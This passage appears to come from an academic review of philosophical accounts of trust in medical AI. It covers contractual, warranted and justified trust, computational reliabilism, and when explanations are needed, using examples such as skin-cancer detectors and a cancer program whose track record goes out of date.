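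Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. A program can do very well in tests and still fail patients with dark skin if the test photographs included few of them, as some real programs have. This example supports their case less than it seems to, since Ryan could say that the program isn't reliable for those patients. A better example might be a hospital that lets a program choose treatments without asking patients what they want. The program could be perfectly reliable at its task, but patients would still have good reason not to trust the arrangement.

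Zanotti and colleagues consider expanding "reliable" to cover such cases, but worry that people would then treat ethics as something engineers can settle during design. Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) gives another reason to keep the word "trust". If people can trust only agents, it becomes harder to say that they distrust a machine.

This kind of trust suits machines and doesn't strictly require explanations. Zanotti and colleagues want AI to be "reasonably transparent", but where that is hard to achieve, they ask for constant assessment of the system instead.

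### Trust that a system will keep its commitments

Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021) proposed an account of trust that does not require goodwill. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) explains this "contractual trust" as the belief that an AI will keep certain stated commitments. For example, the supplier of a program that reads eye scans might promise that it finds 95% of glaucoma cases and works equally well for men and women. The program is trustworthy in these respects if it can perform as promised.

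Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test whether doctors' trust in an AI program is warranted, researchers can secretly give them a worse version and see whether their trust falls. Doctors who trust the program because its screens look professional will trust the worse version just as much, so their trust in the original is unwarranted, even if the original is excellent.

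Ferrario and Loi point out that warranted trust can still be too high. Suppose doctors expect the program to be right 99% of the time when its accuracy is 95%, and 90% of the time when its accuracy is 70%. The program's quality affects their trust, but they overestimate its accuracy in both cases, by 4 points in the first and 20 in the second. Ferrario and Loi therefore think trust should also be justified, meaning that the person has good grounds for believing the system is trustworthy.

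Trust can also be justified without being warranted. A doctor might trust a program after reading a careful report of a trial, not knowing that a clerk had mistakenly filed another product's results under the program's name. The doctor has good grounds for believing that the program works, and it may work, but its quality didn't cause the belief.

Contractual trust requires an explanation only if someone has promised one. Ferrario and Loi note that nobody can use such a promise to prove that trust needs explanations, because whoever asked for the promise had already assumed that trust needs them. The hospital can check the 95% figure against later diagnoses without knowing how the program works.

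Explanations might still help warrant trust if they look different when the program is wrong. But in many experiments they made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and trust that rises whether or not the program is right isn't warranted. The health experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI is worth promoting. A hospital following their advice would therefore not add explanations just to make staff more comfortable with a program.

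### Trust as relying without checking

Ferrario and Loi prefer to define trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They cite Onora O'Neill, who warned in the BBC's Reith Lectures that tightening controls on institutions is a dangerous way to rebuild trust, because controlling them shows a lack of trust. Ferrario and Loi's definition suits machines, and researchers can measure how much people check them. It also separates what people believe about a system from how closely they watch it, which Ferrario and Loi illustrate with four doctors who use the same AI.

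| | Rarely checks the AI | Often checks the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has good grounds for believing it trustworthy | An experienced user who knows its patterns of error | A careful doctor who finds it useful but watches for obvious mistakes |
| Has no such grounds | An enthusiast who likes the interface or has heard colleagues praise it | A new member of staff who has never used it |

Ferrario and Loi think the kind of trust the experienced user has is worth encouraging. The user's belief that the AI is trustworthy must also be their reason for not checking. A doctor doesn't trust the AI in this sense if they would like to check but aren't allowed to.

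Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations "foster trust" only if they give the user good grounds for thinking the AI trustworthy, and the user therefore checks it less. They argue that explanations are unlikely to do this. Tests can establish how reliable a program is without any explanation. Engineers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but afterwards a doctor using the program needs to know only how well the improved version performs. Ferrario and Loi think it is unreasonable to put more faith in an explainable program tested on a little data than in an opaque one that has succeeded in many more cases, and more varied ones.

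They also argue that reading an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is a way of checking it. A doctor who does this for every patient may be using the program well, but isn't trusting it in their sense.

The argument about tests doesn't apply to all software. If a program converts patients' weights from pounds to kilograms, a nurse who reads that it divides by 2.2046 can see that the method is right for every weight, including untested ones, but only because the correct formula is already known. A program that learned to predict disease from old records can't be checked this way, because no correct formula is known. Reading its rules might reveal an obvious fault, but it can't show that the program will predict well. Ferrario and Loi's argument therefore works for the medical systems they have in mind.

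Atf and Lewis describe a related conflict, in which explainability encourages people to assess an AI critically, while full trust means not constantly doubting it. A person can't both doubt and fully trust the same output at once, but can question an AI closely for a few months and then check only unusual cases. One person can also assess the AI while another trusts it.

### Why patients might want a doctor who doubts the AI

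Patients usually have to trust a doctor who uses an AI, not the AI alone. Ferrario and Loi call this pair an "AI-user dyad" and argue that explanations may contribute to the public's trust in it. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a program about whether a patient has skin cancer. The program is usually more accurate than doctors with similar experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. But an explanation shows that the program relied mostly on parts of the photograph far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores its answer.

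The explanation has helped the dermatologist catch a mistake, which gives the patient more reason to trust the diagnosis. It hasn't made the program more reliable or given the dermatologist a reason to check it less. Ferrario and Loi say that for the public to trust AI, people have to trust some of its users not to trust it fully.

Whether the explanations make the dermatologist and the program more reliable together depends on which answers the dermatologist overrules. Each lesion is either cancerous or not, so overruling the program helps only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong.

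Ferrario and Loi accept that researchers need to test this. In the meantime, they suggest treating explainability as a sign that a doctor and an AI system are reliable together, because data on how well individual doctors work with AI are scarce. Hospitals are also unlikely to publish results that would embarrass a doctor. But the experiments give little reason to assume that doctors who see explanations will choose correctly which of the AI's answers to overrule. A hospital could instead give its dermatologists old cases with known outcomes, some with explanations and some without, and publish the average results without naming anyone.

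### Can a good record be enough?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing the results of an opaque system if it is reliable. They start with a problem for post-hoc explanations. If a second program explains how a skin-cancer program works, perhaps with a heatmap, doctors need a reason to believe the second program. If that reason comes from a third program, they need a reason to believe the third. Doctors eventually have to accept a program without an explanation, so Durán and Jongsma think doctors might as well look for reasons to accept the original.

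The argument doesn't apply to a short list of rules, which needs no second program to explain it. Doctors can also test a post-hoc explanation without a third program, by changing the factor it cites and running the system again. But this partly supports Durán and Jongsma, since the doctors would believe the explanation because it passed a test.

Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed in *Grounds for Trust* for computer simulations. It says that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's results because it is a reliable process, which gives scientifically valid results most of the time. Durán calls this an externalist theory, since the justification doesn't depend on showing how the algorithm computes its outputs. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable:

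- Technical performance, including how well its developers designed it, collected its data and tested it.
- Its basis in science, such as the theories and published research it draws on.
- Acceptance by a scientific community after debate and independent testing.

They illustrate the last two with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that draws on medical literature. It identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients. Scientists could debate and test the system's suggestion before relying on it. A surgeon who has to act on a program's diagnosis the next morning has no time for that, so the program needs a much stronger track record.

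"Most of the time" is also a low standard, as a program that is right 51% of the time could meet it. Durán and Pozzi raise the related problem of rare but serious errors. Suppose a generally reliable program classifies a cancer patient as healthy. It still counts as reliable, but should doctors keep using it? One error isn't enough to decide, because even a program that is right 99% of the time will make about ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. The doctors should check whether its mistakes are concentrated in one kind of patient, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

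Developers may also have only a few kinds of evidence, which then count for too much, a problem Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". A system's reliability doesn't help people who have no evidence of it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that responsible users can't assume a system's results are correct, since mistakes may have serious moral and legal consequences.

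Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues more generally that trust in AI doesn't require explanation. Baron accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanation, but argues that these aren't appropriate for AI and that the kinds that are appropriate don't require it. Von Eschenbach's moral trust seems to belong to the first group, since it depends on someone's reasons and motives, while contractual trust and relying without checking seem to belong to the second.

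Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). Robertson, in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), describes their dispute as being about whether people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI if they have sound evidence from its past results. Baron thinks they can, and Fan thinks the AI's opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

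### When the record goes out of date

Duede (2022) argues that past reliability alone can't justify relying on a deep learning model. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how a good record can mislead when circumstances change. A program judges how serious patients' cancers are. When a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory, it correctly diagnoses a serious cancer. Five years later, the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still makes the same diagnosis.

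The hospital could easily miss this. Suppose the program reads 10,000 scans a year, including 200 unclear ones from the factory's postcode, and calls all 200 serious. While the factory was open, 180 of those diagnoses were right, but now only 60 are. The program makes 120 more mistakes a year, but its overall accuracy falls by just 1.2 percentage points. Individual mistakes are also hard to spot, because if a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused harm, nobody finds out that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment.

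An explanation might have revealed the problem much sooner. If doctors had seen that the program relied on the postcode, those who knew about the factory could have discounted its diagnoses as soon as the factory closed. Without an explanation, the hospital might not connect the closure with its software. This is a good argument for explanations, because people can learn from them which changes to watch for.

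This example doesn't prove that explanations are necessary. The hospital could also find the fault by repeating its trials regularly and checking the results for each area, though some patients might have needless operations first. An explanation would help only if it was faithful and reached someone who knew about the factory, since a doctor new to the area might not see why the postcode mattered.

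Doctors have long used treatments without understanding them. Véliz and colleagues mention aspirin, which doctors used for many years before they knew how it worked. But they point out that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital that relies on an opaque system's record should therefore retest the system after every update and whenever the hospital's patients or equipment change.

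A record of accuracy can't settle some questions. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. Patients disagree about this, so there is no correct answer to test the program against. Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque recommendation could undermine patients' ability to give informed consent. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a reliable diagnosis doesn't by itself justify a treatment. Patients would need to know what the program is optimizing for and be able to choose something else, but they might not need to know how its network works.

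There may also be a duty to explain decisions even if people could trust the system without explanations. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) defends a duty to make algorithms explicable, though other duties can sometimes outweigh it. Cheon thinks explicable algorithms would support warranted trust among the people affected by decisions and the autonomy of the people who make them.

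### Building a system that deserves trust

Kästner and colleagues advise engineers to make a system trustworthy before trying to get people to trust it. Engineers have more control over how a system works than over people's attitudes, which also depend on advertising, friends and past experience. A trustworthy system is also likely to do less harm, whether or not people trust it. And trust based on good experiences should last longer than trust in a product that will eventually disappoint people.

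Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Working properly includes being fair where fairness matters, even if the specification doesn't mention it. A new cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it, but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Kästner and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation can help give the oncologist the missing justification.

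Their definition requires a justification, but not necessarily an explanation. The engineer could show the oncologist the results of a good trial. Kästner and colleagues expect explanations to be useful as justification more often than Ferrario and Loi do, and they are more likely to be right when a system is new or has moved to an unfamiliar setting, because people then have less of a record to go on. The definition also means that a company can make a product more trustworthy to its users by publishing its test results, without changing the product.

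The reverse case, a system that people can explain but shouldn't trust, is easier to find. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained to tell criminals from other people by their photographs. Its reported accuracy was high. Someone might show that it uses the curve of the mouth or the distance between the eyes, but that wouldn't explain why people commit crimes or give a judge a good reason to send anyone to prison. Good results on one set of photographs also don't show that the network would work on others.

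In the table below, "explainable" means users can understand why the system gives its outputs, and "trustworthy" means they would be right to rely on it for the task described.

| | Trustworthy | Not trustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainable | A short list of rules for predicting electrical faults, which engineers regularly check against the faults that occur | A face classifier that shows which features led it to call someone a criminal |
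| Not explainable | A skin-cancer program that a hospital has tested on patients like its own and tests again after every update | The program that judges how serious cancers are, after the factory has closed |
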